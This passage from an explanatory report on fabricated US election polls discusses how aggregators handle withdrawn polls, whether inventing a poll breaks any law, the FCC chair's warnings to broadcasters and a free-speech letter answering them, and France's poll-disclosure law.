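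Aggregators have to choose between removing a false poll and labeling it. FiftyPlusOne removed the Public Sentiment Institute's polls but kept Patriot Polling's earlier ones, marked as partisan, because readers may need them to understand what its averages looked like at the time. Removing a poll stops it from affecting the average, but a reader who remembers it may not learn why it disappeared. A separate public list of withdrawn polls would solve this, and reporters could search it when they come across an old figure.

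Correcting an aggregator's table can also help keep the numbers out of chatbots' answers, since the answers that Innovating for the Public Good collected mostly cited such tables. A chatbot that searches the web should stop finding the numbers there once the aggregator removes them, but it could still find them in old news articles or in copies that other sites made before the correction.

### What the law covers

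Bass's spokesman said that anyone who tried to influence elections in bad faith should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". It isn't clear that inventing a poll breaks any law in the United States. In *I Hope it Gives a Really Good Lesson Going Forward*, the law professor Jonathan Turley calls Prakash a liar but thinks he is unlikely to face legal consequences.

Turley relies on United States v. Alvarez, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the law used to prosecute a man for falsely claiming to have won the Medal of Honor. Turley says the Court held that lies can't be criminalized, which is too broad, since perjury and fraud are still crimes. In his own example, the government couldn't punish Alvarez just for lying about the medal, but could have prosecuted him for using the lie to collect veterans' benefits or donations.

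On the known facts, Prakash is protected, since nobody has shown that he made money from the polls. Laws against market manipulation could apply to a fabricator who traded on a false poll.

Wedgewood is more exposed to prosecution because it raised money from the public for its Nebraska poll. Even if that poll was real, prosecutors might argue that donors gave only because they believed the firm's other polls were genuine. That would be harder to prove, since the donors would have received the poll they were promised.

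A client who pays for a poll and gets invented results has a clearer complaint, and Daily Kos sued Research 2000 on that basis. A candidate would have more trouble proving harm. Turley suggests that Median's Wisconsin poll may have led Francesca Hong to spend the final days of her campaign in rural areas instead of the cities where she was stronger. But genuine polls also showed Hong more than 20 points ahead, so she could easily have made the same choice without Median's poll.

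Election law doesn't clearly fill the gap. In TechFreedom's letter of November 2, 2026, *"Fake Polls," News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment*, scholars and free-speech organizations argue that the Supreme Court has read the government's interest in protecting elections narrowly, to cover deception, intimidation and fraud connected with voting or registering to vote. That would include a false statement about where to vote, but probably not one about who is ahead.

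The letter replied to Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television and radio stations. On October 21, the day after Wedgewood confessed, Carr posted a warning about a "significant surge in entirely Fake Polls and Suppression Polls". He advised broadcasters not to violate their obligations by airing such polls (TALKERS, *FCC Chair Carr Threatens Media Over "Fake Polls"*, 2026). He also complained that some broadcasters had aired polls "without regard to basic journalistic ethics" (Hearn, *FCC's Carr Warns Broadcasters About Airing Fake Polls*, 2026).

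Carr cited two FCC policies, but TechFreedom's letter makes a good case that neither applies. The broadcast hoax rule covers knowingly false information about a crime or a catastrophe, so it wouldn't cover a fake poll. The news distortion policy covers deliberate distortion and requires evidence from outside the broadcast that the station's owners or managers were involved. No evidence suggests that any station's managers knew Wedgewood's polls were invented. The FCC also doesn't license newspapers, websites or poll aggregators, where most of the known coverage of Wedgewood appeared.

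The signatories openly oppose Carr's approach, but their worry about its effects is reasonable. A station that could lose its license over a "fake" poll may skip sound polls that the government dislikes. Carr had raised the subject weeks before Wedgewood confessed, after President Trump complained about an NBC host who said the candidates Trump endorsed had "mixed results". The letter quotes FCC commissioner Anna Gomez as saying broadcasters around the country had asked her office which topics were too risky to cover. She said this in July, before the warnings about polls, so the broadcasters' fear was general and not a reaction to these threats.

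A 1977 French law, since amended, requires anyone who first publishes an election poll to say who conducted it, who paid for it, how many people took part, when they did so, and what the questions were. Before publication, the pollster must file a notice with a national polling commission describing how it chose people and adjusted the results. The commission can check the work and order corrections. The law also bans publishing new election polls on the day of the vote or the day before. A fabricator could file a false notice, just as Wedgewood gave the Times false answers, but the commission can demand the documents behind a poll, while an American aggregator can only request them.

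According to Vincent, most European countries treat prediction markets as gambling, and many have banned Kalshi and Polymarket or blocked local users. In the United States, more than a dozen states have sued on similar grounds, while the federal futures regulator has supported the companies.

No criminal charges over the Median or Wedgewood polls have come to light, and neither has any bill in Congress or a state legislature responding to them. In October, Clement wrote that the people behind both firms had faced no public accountability. That is slightly overstated for Prakash, whom The Guardian had named, but still true of whoever ran Wedgewood.
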